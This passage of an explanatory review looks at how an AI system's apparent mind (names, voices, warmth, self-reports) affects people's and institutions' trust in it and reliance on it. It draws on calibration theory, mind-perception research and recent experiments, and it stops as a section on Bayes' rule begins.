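# Trust in AI systems that seem to have minds: regulators, employers and professional users

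## Trust, reliance and the appearance of a mind

Trust in artificial intelligence is the willingness of people and organisations to depend on software that drafts documents, gives advice or makes decisions. Research on it began with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Current AI systems converse, explain their output and answer to names, and many users get the impression that they think, understand or care. That impression is called an *apparent mind*, whether or not the system has a mind. It matters to hospitals, courts, firms and regulators because they have to decide how much work to give these systems and how closely to check the results.

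*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with managers that attached two different descriptions to identical documents. For example, a draft budget that a finance manager must sign could be described as something the manager produced with "an AI tool", or as the work of ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which has reported to the manager for six months and appears on the department's organisational chart. Comparing the two descriptions helps to separate four questions that people tend to blur when they talk about "trusting AI".

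ALEX-3 has a name, a job and a boss, which may lead a manager to picture something with a mind that knows its work. But the description mentions no thoughts or feelings, so an effect of the job title is not necessarily an effect of an apparent mind. Nothing in the budget could settle whether the system actually has a mind. *Reliability* is how often a system performs correctly on the task and under the conditions in which people use it. Here the two drafts contain the same errors, though a humanlike manner might indicate something about competence in other cases. The institution relies on the system once the manager signs without recomputing the totals, or the firm drops its second reviewer. A manager can skip the check even while thinking of ALEX-3 as just a spreadsheet program.

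Experts disagree deeply about whether any AI system has a mind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) separates that question from whether users should attribute mental states to AI, and describes three positions. On the "mindless machines" view, these attributions are false and inappropriate. On the roleplay view, they are literally false but useful, much as a reader follows a novel by asking what the characters want. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, it may be appropriate to say that large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) have beliefs and desires in a limited sense and to some degree, leaving aside whether they are conscious. A manager who held any of these views would still have to decide whether to check the budget.

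### Trust that matches capability

The most influential account of trust in machines comes from engineering psychology. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will further someone's goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. A manager may trust the budget tool and still write the budget by hand because starting the tool takes more time than it saves. Another manager, with forty drafts and an hour left, may sign them all without trusting any of them.

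Researchers have found that people can rely on an AI system either less or more than their stated trust suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. It also cites a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how an office uses the drafts an AI system produces.

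Lee and See argue that a person's trust in automation should match what the automation can do, which sometimes means trusting it little. They call this match *calibration*. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. Applied to behaviour, calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. *Overreliance* is following a system's output, or leaving it unchecked, more than its reliability warrants. How much checking a given error rate calls for also depends on how serious an error would be, so overreliance doesn't begin at any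 single error rate.

Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular kinds of work. Suppose ALEX-3 gets 98 per cent of drafts right for established departments and 80 per cent for a unit that the firm has just acquired, and one draft in six comes from the new unit. A manager who expects 95 per cent accuracy everywhere is right overall but will still sign too many bad budgets for the new unit. In Lee and See's terms, trust has poor *resolution* when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low *functional specificity* when it attaches to the whole system and ignores differences between functions, and low *temporal specificity* when it doesn't change with conditions, for instance after the firm reorganises its accounts.

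*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system missed. Everett and colleagues recount simulated flight tasks, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, in which people with automated recommendations made more errors of commission and omission than people without them. Automation bias does not require an apparent mind, since the Royal Majesty's crew relied on a navigation system that could not converse. Before attributing overreliance to ALEX-3's apparent intelligence, researchers would need to compare ALEX-3 with an equally accurate tool that does not seem intelligent.

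In Lee and See's account, an apparent mind can still affect trust through the information on which people base it. This information concerns the automation's *performance* (what it does and how dependably), its *process* (how it works and whether its methods suit the task) and its *purpose* (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended). In trust between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence. Lee and See hold that automation embodies its designers' intentions and has none of its own, but that people may credit it with motives as it becomes more sophisticated and acquires human features such as speech. People also sometimes trust automation before they have seen how it performs. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it, and judgements of dependability and predictability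 became important only later. A job description for ALEX-3 might similarly lead people to start with faith in it.

Everett and colleagues make a related distinction between performance trust and moral trust, the attitude that a system is ethical and sincere. People can hold moral trust in a system that has no morals, because moral trust depends on how they perceive the system.

### What people attribute, and why

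*Mind attribution* is a person's judgement that a system has some mental capacity, and it varies in kind as well as amount. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed more than 2,000 people online about 13 characters, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Respondents rated each character on capacities such as hunger, fear, memory and self-control. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that the ratings fell along two independent dimensions: *experience*, the capacity to feel, and *agency*, the capacity for self-control, morality and planning. The infant scored high on experience and low on agency, God scored the reverse, and normal adults scored high on both.

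"Agency" also means the power to act, so *attributed intelligence* is a clearer name for the capacities to reason, remember, plan and decide. Kurt Gray argues that people hold an entity responsible when they perceive agency in it and grant it moral worth when they perceive experience. A manager who sees ALEX-3 as a shrewd planner might defer to it or blame it, while one who suspects that it can suffer might worry about switching it off.

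Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, applied the scheme to 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, with 975 participants in the United States. On planning and self-control, every AI system scored above inanimate objects, and the highest, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program Cicero, scored about the same as a chicken. On pleasure and pain, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. The order was different for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Cicero scored relatively low, while a Tesla Full Self-Driving car ranked with a chimpanzee. This difference may be partly due to the measure, which included how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, a question that applies naturally to a car. Still, people seem able to hold a machine responsible without attributing much of a mind to it. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions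 of mind perception, though research on robots has again found two.

Some surveys seem to contradict the comparison with a rock. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries, roughly a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. An average can be near zero even when a minority feels sure, and "at some point" includes people who believed it only briefly. The systems have also changed since these surveys, and Everett and colleagues warn that findings in this field may become outdated.

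People's words also don't always reveal what they believe. Shevlin calls an attribution ironic when the speaker does not mean it literally and unironic when the speaker would stand by it on reflection. Someone who grumbles that ALEX-3 hates the travel budget is probably joking. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, was not joking when he said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and he sought legal representation for it. He also released transcripts in which LaMDA's replies included claims to be aware of its own existence. Such replies are *self-reports*, a system's statements about its own states, reasons, confidence or values.

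*Anthropomorphism* is describing, designing or perceiving a non-human thing as if it were human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, propose three psychological causes of it:

- *Elicited agent knowledge*: people know a great deal about human beings, and they use that knowledge when it comes readily to mind and seems to apply. A name and a job title would help.
- *Effectance motivation*: people want to explain and understand what other agents do. A budget line that changes for no visible reason calls for a story, such as that ALEX-3 "got confused" by the merger.
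- *Sociality motivation*: people want company. An employee who works alone all day with a chatbot may be readier to find someone there.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the second of these causes in five studies. When they made a non-human agent seem less predictable, people anthropomorphised it more. A manager who is reassured by a humanlike impression may therefore be responding to unpredictability, which is ordinarily a reason to check more.

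All three causes concern the person who perceives a mind in the system. Shevlin adds that chatbots seem human partly because companies chose to build them that way, a trend he calls "anthropomimetic". A firm that names its software ALEX-3 makes a similar choice on a smaller scale.

### The dispute over trusting a machine

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting ALEX-3 at all. The argument goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", which distinguishes trust from reliance on the grounds that failed reliance brings disappointment, whereas failed trust can amount to betrayal. A manager is annoyed when a spreadsheet drops a row, but has a grievance against a colleague who hides a shortfall. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier describes trust as including a belief in the other's goodwill and competence, which grounds a willingness to remain within their power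 and to give them discretion.

Baier bases trust on goodwill, but other writers base it on commitment, so that trusting people means counting on them to honour an obligation. On both accounts, the trusted party needs motives or an ability to respond to norms. Critics argue that AI systems have neither, so people can rely on them as they rely on a chair but cannot trust them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and critic of the European Union's guidelines on the subject, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the objection's historical and philosophical roots. The definition also reflects a practical fear that someone who trusts ALEX-3 as a colleague may hold it responsible, instead of the developer or the firm, when the budget turns out wrong.

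Everett and colleagues answer that even if the philosophers are right, whether people in fact treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question. They cite work by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants found the sentence "I trust the AI" natural, but not the same sentence about the moon or a number. On this view, trust in AI is a real attitude whose causes and effects researchers can study, whatever AI systems are like. Lee and See's definition suits this research because it requires a goal, some uncertainty and some vulnerability, but not goodwill. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical paper, goes further and defends the concept of trustworthy AI as a way to capture the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI systems.

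A sceptic can reply that usage does not settle whether an attitude suits its object. If speakers credit AI with intentions that it lacks, their comfort with saying they trust it reflects that mistake. The moon is also a weak comparison, because people say that they trust a rope or a set of brakes and mean only that they expect it to hold. The designers' intentions that Lee and See find embodied in automation seem to be grounds for trusting or distrusting the designers rather than the automation.

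The psychologists have the stronger argument about what to study, because an attitude that rests on a confusion can still lead a manager to sign, and an institution that ignored it on philosophical grounds would be badly prepared. But Baier's distinction is useful once something has gone wrong. A firm can hold a vendor to a contract or discipline an employee, but it can't do either to ALEX-3. Even if Shevlin's minimal cognitive agents exist, having something like beliefs and desires would not by itself give them goodwill towards the people who rely on them. A high score on a trust questionnaire also cannot show that the firm was entitled to rely on the drafts.

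### When the trust is institutional

Most of the people in an organisation who depend on an AI system may never have judged it themselves. Lee and See report that organisational research distinguishes trust between persons, which rests on shared values, from institutional trust, which rests on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated.

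"Institutionally salient trust" is not a standard term, and it is easiest to define by what organisations do. An *institutional trust decision* is an organisation's decision to buy an AI system, authorise it, plan staffing around it, defer to it or stop checking it. In procurement, a few people usually choose a vendor for everyone else. Authorisation sets what data the system may read and what it may do. Wiles and colleagues describe an imagined accounts-payable agent that may schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run but cannot release money until a human manager approves. Job design then determines what people do around the system, for instance whether a clerk who used to enter invoices now reviews them, or leaves and is not replaced.

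Review rules set the amount of *human oversight*, meaning review of the output by a person with the authority to correct or reject it. A firm might require review of every draft, one in ten, or only those the system marks as doubtful. Under the last rule, the firm relies on the system both to write the draft and to report where the draft is weak.

Sign-off puts a person's name to the result. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the effective control that comes from initiative and information. A manager who must approve forty budgets has formal authority over all of them. If the schedule allows ninety seconds for each, most of the real authority lies with whatever produced the drafts, even if nobody decided to trust it. Such arrangements can also leave an *accountability gap*, a difference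 between who people feel is responsible for an error and who they can hold accountable for it.

An organisation can rely heavily on a system that few of its members trust. A low price or a contract signed at head office may be reason enough to use it. Everett and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence that the public trusts it, and suggest that some people favour AI partly because it lets them deflect responsibility.

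An apparent mind can affect these arrangements by influencing the few people who make the decisions. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom that examined whether middle managers act as gatekeepers to adoption. Where they do, one manager's impression of a system can determine whether a whole department uses it. An apparent mind can also affect the reviewers who see the system's output every day, since they may check work differently when it seems to come from a colleague rather than a tool. The size of this effect depends on how much discretion the rules allow. A clerk who must recompute every total will do so however intelligent ALEX-3 seems, but a clerk who can choose which totals to check may be swayed by that impression.

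## Which signs of a mind change people's trust in AI

An AI system's apparent mind affects people's reliance on it in two steps. First, something about the system, or how other people describe it, makes it seem to think or feel. Then that impression changes what people do with its output. Either step can fail. For example, a warm voice may make a chatbot seem more human without leading anyone to follow its advice. Many experiments measure only one step, which is a large part of why their results seem to conflict.

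### What makes a system seem to have a mind

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Participants then wrote what had made the chat feel, or not feel, like talking to a human. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5 per cent how quickly it replied. Only 9 per cent mentioned intelligence, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

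The results were different when the same people rated the chatbot on five-point scales, with 90 per cent putting it on the "intelligent" side and 75 per cent on the "conscious" side. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that people endorse such traits partly because the survey has just mentioned them. A user who would never have raised the subject can still rate the chatbot as conscious, so these scores are weak evidence that most users ordinarily think of it that way.

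What a system says about itself can also affect how conscious it seems. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Korean adults to rate how conscious an AI system seemed in each of 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers had already scored every passage on eight features, such as fluency, logical reasoning and empathy. Kang and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each participant, and 82 of these were statistically significant. For 39 of these 82 participants, the system seemed more conscious when it reflected on itself and its own states, and for 35 it seemed more conscious when it expressed emotions. For 39, it seemed less conscious when it displayed knowledge.

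So the remarks that make a system seem to have an inner life differ from those that make it seem well informed. People also differed in what they responded to. Fluent language made the system seem more conscious to one group of participants and less conscious to another. However, the researchers took the passages from 39 conversations they generated for the study, and a passage full of self-reflection probably differs from the others in ways the eight scores don't capture.

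Voice and wording are easier to vary on purpose. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 people in the United States, aged 18 to 90, used a simulated language model. It answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself "I" or "the system". With speech, people anthropomorphised the system more and rated its information as more accurate. Saying "I" had less effect, raising ratings of accuracy and lowering ratings of risk in only one context. The higher accuracy ratings are a concern because a voice is no evidence that an answer is true. However, the paper reports what people thought of the information, not whether they acted on it.

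Names and manners also affect how human a system seems. In a second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two sets of features in GPT-4o. The design features were a human name (Alex or a local equivalent), a human emoji, informal writing and humanlike pauses before replies. The social features included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Each set raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, and the two together raised them by about 0.4. Neither set made the chatbot seem more intelligent, competent or conscious.

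### How other people describe the system

People also form beliefs about AI from advertisements, news stories and colleagues. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The "machine" video explained that language models generate text by predicting the next word. The "tool" video described tasks the models are good for, such as summarising. The "companion" video presented them as social partners that might be able to connect with people. All participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from one to seven.

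People who saw the companion video attributed more of a mind to language models, with an average rating of 2.76 against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for intelligence, which Chen and colleagues call cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily capacities such as tiredness. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own. It appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. People who saw the machine video did not attribute less of a mind to language models than people who watched no video.

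Subtler framing may have no effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described the technology in either humanlike or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models. A video that openly presents language models as social partners, even if only in part, is probably a stronger influence than the metaphors in a news story, which may explain why Chen and colleagues' result differed. Stone's participants also already had firm views. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults, and its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots.

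Humanlike product descriptions, a particular worry for critics of AI marketing, did not clearly increase trust in a study by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. The researchers asked 954 people, mostly in South Africa and the United Kingdom, to choose between pairs of imaginary products, one with a humanlike description and the other with a plain one, assigned at random. An email assistant called Cameron, for example, ran on "artificial intelligence" in one version and on "automatic pattern matching" in the other. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

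The type of product seemed to matter more. People preferred humanlike descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of the two studies but not in the second, and with this many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. Some participants did not realise that the plain descriptions referred to AI. One trusted the pattern-matching version of Cameron with data "more than any AI".

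Inie and colleagues measured trust but not how far people saw the products as having minds. The humanlike wording may have failed to make the products seem more like they had minds, as in Stone's study, or it may have done so without affecting trust. Either way, words such as "knows" and "decides" in a brochure probably do not reliably make the public trust a product more.

The evidence is mixed on how familiarity with AI relates to the impression that it has a mind. Kang and colleagues found that people who knew more about language models, and people who used chatbots more often, rated it more likely that an AI system could be conscious (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). The correlation with use doesn't show whether using chatbots creates the impression or the impression makes people want to use them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily people had used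 AI and how human the chatbot seemed to them.

Seeing a language model give bad answers may lower people's view of its intelligence more than simply using one does. In Chen and colleagues' second study, participants answered factual questions with the help of Theta, a fictitious language model whose answers were wrong half the time and contradicted themselves half the time. Among people who had watched the companion video or the tool video, those who rated language models after working with Theta attributed less intelligence to them than those who rated them beforehand. The sample as a whole showed no such difference.

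### Attributed intelligence, attributed experience and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined the second step by comparing people's beliefs about ChatGPT with how they used advice attributed to it. They recruited US adults in July and August 2024, matched to the census by age and gender, and analysed the answers of 410. Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, the participant saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch to it.

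The researchers had taken the advice from people who answered the same questions in an earlier study, not from ChatGPT, which let them control its accuracy and format. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the participants' first answers (62.7 per cent). It contradicted participants on 39 per cent of the questions, and they switched to it in 58 per cent of those cases. Switching brought little benefit, as their final answers were right 63.1 per cent of the time.

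Either before or after the quiz, participants used a scale from 1 to 100 to rate whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these states were aspects of intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten were aspects of experience, such as guilt and pleasure. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. On consciousness, 43 per cent of participants gave the lowest score.

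People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more often. An intelligence rating ten points higher went with switching to its advice about three percentage points more often (regression coefficient 0.31). People who attributed more experience to it followed its advice less often (coefficient −1.04). A conventional test barely supports the second result (p = 0.042), though the Bayesian analysis supports it more firmly.

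These coefficients do not show that experience matters three times as much as intelligence, because the statistical model also lets the effect of each rating depend on the other. Unless Colombatto and colleagues first centred the ratings on their averages, −1.04 is the effect of experience only for a participant who sees no intelligence in ChatGPT. In that case, the interaction term they report (0.01) would bring the figure to about −0.45 for someone with an average view of its intelligence. They themselves describe the relationship as weak.

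Consciousness had worried commentators most, but the researchers found strong evidence against a positive correlation between attributing it to AI and following AI advice. The data were about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Even after more than doubling their planned sample, the researchers could not tell whether there was a slight negative correlation. One possible reason is that people who call ChatGPT conscious tend to attribute both intelligence and experience to it, and these correlate with following advice in opposite directions.

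Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said that they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't follow it more. Stated trust was still related to behaviour, as participants who said that they trusted ChatGPT on the quiz switched to its answers more often (r = 0.58). But researchers who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that people trust an AI system more when it seems conscious, and would have been wrong about behaviour.

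Accuracy had little influence on whether participants followed the advice. Those who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to follow it, and participants followed it about as often in the last 20 questions as in the first 20. This is partly understandable, because the quiz gave them hardly any way to discover that the advice was poor. Perceived intelligence was still a bad guide here, because those who thought ChatGPT was intelligent deferred more to advice that was no better than their own guesses.

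These findings do not show that seeming intelligent *causes* people to rely on a system. The researchers measured people's views of ChatGPT without experimentally changing them, and someone who has had good results from it might both rate it as intelligent and take its advice. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT was also associated with frequent use of companion apps such as Replika, but not with chatbot use in general, so people with different views of ChatGPT may differ in many other ways. The data are also from mid-2024, and people who think today's far more capable systems are intelligent have better grounds for following their advice.

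An experiment by Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, provides evidence about causation. The researchers had 115 people, mostly around 20 years old, each hold 18 short exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions to make it more or less warm and more or less competent. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no detectable effect on them.

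For the other participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied two kinds of empathy. A chatbot that was better at inferring what the user felt gained about half a point of trust. One that gave more of an impression of sharing those feelings seemed more human but gained no trust. This resembles the pattern in Colombatto and colleagues' data, where capacities for thinking did more for trust than capacities for feeling. However, a chatbot instructed to be minimally competent may give worse answers, so some of the large effect of competence could be a sensible, well-calibrated reaction to bad output. The study also measured trust only by asking participants about it.

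### The car called Iris

An older experiment seems to support a simpler view, that people trust machines more when the machines seem to have minds. Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator for *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). One group drove a normal car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice. The voice spoke a version of the script that the experimenter read aloud to the second group. Participants filled in a questionnaire after a first course. On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in an accident they could hardly avoid.

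The researchers took calmness in the crash as a sign of trust. They measured participants' heart rates, and 42 observers rated from videos how startled the participants looked. People in the car called Iris stayed calmer than people in the nameless self-driving car, a medium to large effect (d = 0.68), and rated their car as having more of a mind. But in the questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the car.

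Colombatto and colleagues' findings complicate this result but don't contradict it. Waytz and colleagues measured "mind" with four questions about how smart the car was and how well it could look ahead, plan a route and "feel" what was happening around it. The first three concern intelligence, and for a car, "feeling" its surroundings sounds more like detecting traffic than having emotions. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people trust a car more when it seems more intelligent, but not that they would trust it more if it seemed capable of joy or fear.

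The researchers also added the name, gender and voice together, so the experiment can't show which of them calmed the drivers. Even a voice alone could have reassured drivers for several reasons. It may make a car seem cleverer, friendlier or more present, and in this experiment it also meant that the car, rather than the experimenter, explained what was about to happen. To isolate the effect of an apparent mind, researchers would need some features that make a car seem more intelligent without making it seem warmer, and others that do the reverse.

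Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study comes close to the second of these, since its humanlike chatbot seemed warmer and more human but no more intelligent or competent. Participants then played a game with real incentives in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI system. They entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, although they sent the humanlike version more messages. The study was large enough to rule out even a small average effect on the amount entrusted (above d = 0.20). This is the result one would expect if attributed intelligence is what matters for trust. However, the game tests whether people expect fair treatment, which is closer to moral trust than to confidence that a budget adds up.

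Chen and colleagues' companion video raised both attributed intelligence and attributed emotion but had no visible effect on reliance. In their second study, participants answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing Theta's answers. They gave the same answer as Theta 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 74 per cent after the tool video, 75 per cent after the machine video and 76 per cent after no video. These results are evidence against any large effect of attributed intelligence, though each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The companion video also raised attributed intelligence only modestly, and the increase in attributed emotion may have offset any effect on reliance.

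Participants agreed with Theta less when it contradicted itself, and those who had watched the machine video agreed least, 57 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent across all participants. The video had not changed how much of a mind people saw in language models, so it probably worked in some other way, perhaps by teaching viewers that a fluent answer can be a string of likely words. People can therefore become more vigilant without seeing less of a mind in a system.

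### When people say one thing and do another

Studies differ on whether apparent minds affect what people say about trust or how they behave. Colombatto and colleagues linked apparent consciousness to stated trust but not to behaviour, and they cite earlier work in which humanlike agents affected stated trust more than behaviour. Drivers in the car called Iris showed the opposite pattern, reacting more calmly but with no significant difference in what they said. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people who watched the companion video reported less trust in language models than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 on a seven-point scale), but reliance in the second study was about the same for both videos.

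People can also be influenced by a source that they say they distrust. *Do not fear your robot overlords* reports two experiments in which participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between, and earlier research had found that almost-human robots make people uneasy. Its appearance did not affect how much the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to the question of trust. A reviewer who describes ALEX-3 as creepy in a survey may therefore still be misled by its mistakes.

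The studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours: staying calm in a simulated crash, switching an answer about Colombia and entrusting points in a game. A single attitude is unlikely to govern all three. For an institution, the most relevant behaviour is whether people check the output, and none of these experiments was designed mainly to measure that.

### Errors, betrayal and stakes

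A humanlike system might also keep people's trust for longer once it starts to fail. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust fell less when the agent was more humanlike, especially when participants were more uncertain. The differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents also behaved as people do when they want to repair trust. This *trust resilience*, as the researchers call it, is useful when a good system makes a rare mistake, but it also means that people rely for too long on a system that is getting steadily worse.

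The effect may not be robust. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. The helpers' reliability fell in stages from 100 per cent to zero. Trust declined at different rates for different helpers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The replication was small and used a different task, so it does not refute the original result. But it makes it risky to assume that trust in ALEX-3 would survive a run of bad budgets better than trust in an anonymous spreadsheet.

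In theory, an apparent mind could also reduce trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theory, published in the *Academy of Management Review*, that starts from *betrayal aversion*, people's reluctance to risk being betrayed. A person who expects a system to think, plan and act for itself can feel betrayed when it fails, and the prospect of that feeling is a reason not to trust it. A name, a gender and a voice may make a system seem capable and benevolent but also make its possible failure more painful, and the second effect could outweigh the first.

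The theory also predicts that the more agency a system seems to have, the more people ask whether the system itself is trustworthy, rather than its designer. A firm that interviewed ALEX-3 like a job candidate might therefore forget to investigate the company that built it.

This is a theoretical model, not an experiment, and some evidence points the other way. People who thought ChatGPT was good at planning and deciding followed its advice more. But they were answering a quiz about populations, where ChatGPT had little opportunity to betray anyone. Betrayal aversion seems more plausible when a system has discretion over something a person cares about, for instance if ALEX-3 negotiated with suppliers for the manager. Researchers could test this by varying how much discretion the same system has and checking whether a humanlike presentation raises trust when discretion is low and reduces it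 when discretion is high.

Whether a chatbot's warmth helps depends on what is at stake. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Participants first talked about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma, and the chatbot recommended either accepting some harm to prevent a greater one or refusing to cause harm at all.

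The chatbot's style alone had little effect on whether it seemed capable of moral choice or moral feeling. People tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy when the dilemma involved no risk of death. When lives were at risk, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the formal one, especially when it recommended the trade-off. Zhang interprets this as a preference for a manner that fits the seriousness of the decision. If so, a friendly tone that suits questions about holiday allowances could count against the same system in a discussion of redundancies.

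The subject of a conversation may also matter, but the evidence is thin. Kadambi and colleagues assigned participants to talk about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and report that personal subjects strengthened the effects of the chatbot's manner. However, the subject explained little additional variation in people's ratings, and no direct comparison between two subjects remained significant after statistical correction. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might trust a system more if it seemed capable of emotion and its advice concerned relationships or mental health, but their quiz could not test this.

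Country may matter too. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study, humanlike features increased stated trust in Brazil. In Japan, the version with a name and informal manners but without the added warmth reduced it. Each group had only about 100 people in each country, so these findings are tentative and need further research. They suggest that a multinational firm should not assume an assistant tested in one country will have the same effect in another.

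### From the general public to institutions

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public or a student, working alone, for a small payment or course credit, on a task with no consequences. Chen and colleagues excluded people with technical expertise. They also point out that they tested only a single message and simple factual questions, whereas people increasingly use language models to write official reports or get medical advice. A hospital pharmacist, by contrast, knows the subject, may lose a licence over a mistake, and has seen the same system at work for months.

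Some of these differences should make professionals better than study participants at catching wrong answers, while others may make them worse. Expertise should make errors easier to notice, and accountability is a reason to look for them. But a participant with 40 quiz questions has plenty of time for each, while a professional with 40 files may not. Months of use could teach a pharmacist exactly where a system fails, or could produce a habit of clicking "accept". Experiments in which people use an unfamiliar system for half an hour cannot show which of these happens.

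Institutions also make decisions that no participant in these studies had to make, such as choosing a vendor or removing a second reviewer. In a committee, one member's impression that a system is intelligent might have less influence, or more if that member convinces the rest. Experiments with managers and with public officials come closer to these decisions.

The public samples can test general claims about how people respond to apparent minds, and they count against the claim that humanlike features reliably increase trust. They also give institutions a reason to look at whether users attribute intelligence to a system before looking at whether they attribute feelings to it. On this evidence, an employee who thinks ALEX-3 is very intelligent is more likely to skip the arithmetic than one who thinks it feels sad.

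But an effect can matter in an organisation even if a laboratory study finds no sign of it. If calling a system a colleague made people accept its output two percentage points more often, Chen and colleagues' study could not have detected the difference. In a firm that processes 100,000 invoices a year, 2,000 more would pass without a challenge, and whether that was harmful would depend on how many of them were wrong.

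## What an apparent mind says about reliability

A manager who thinks ALEX-3 is intelligent, and so checks its budgets less, may be making a mistake or saving time sensibly. That depends on whether the features that make a system seem to have a mind are more common in systems that work well than in systems that don't.

### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a sign should change someone's opinion. In its odds form, it is:

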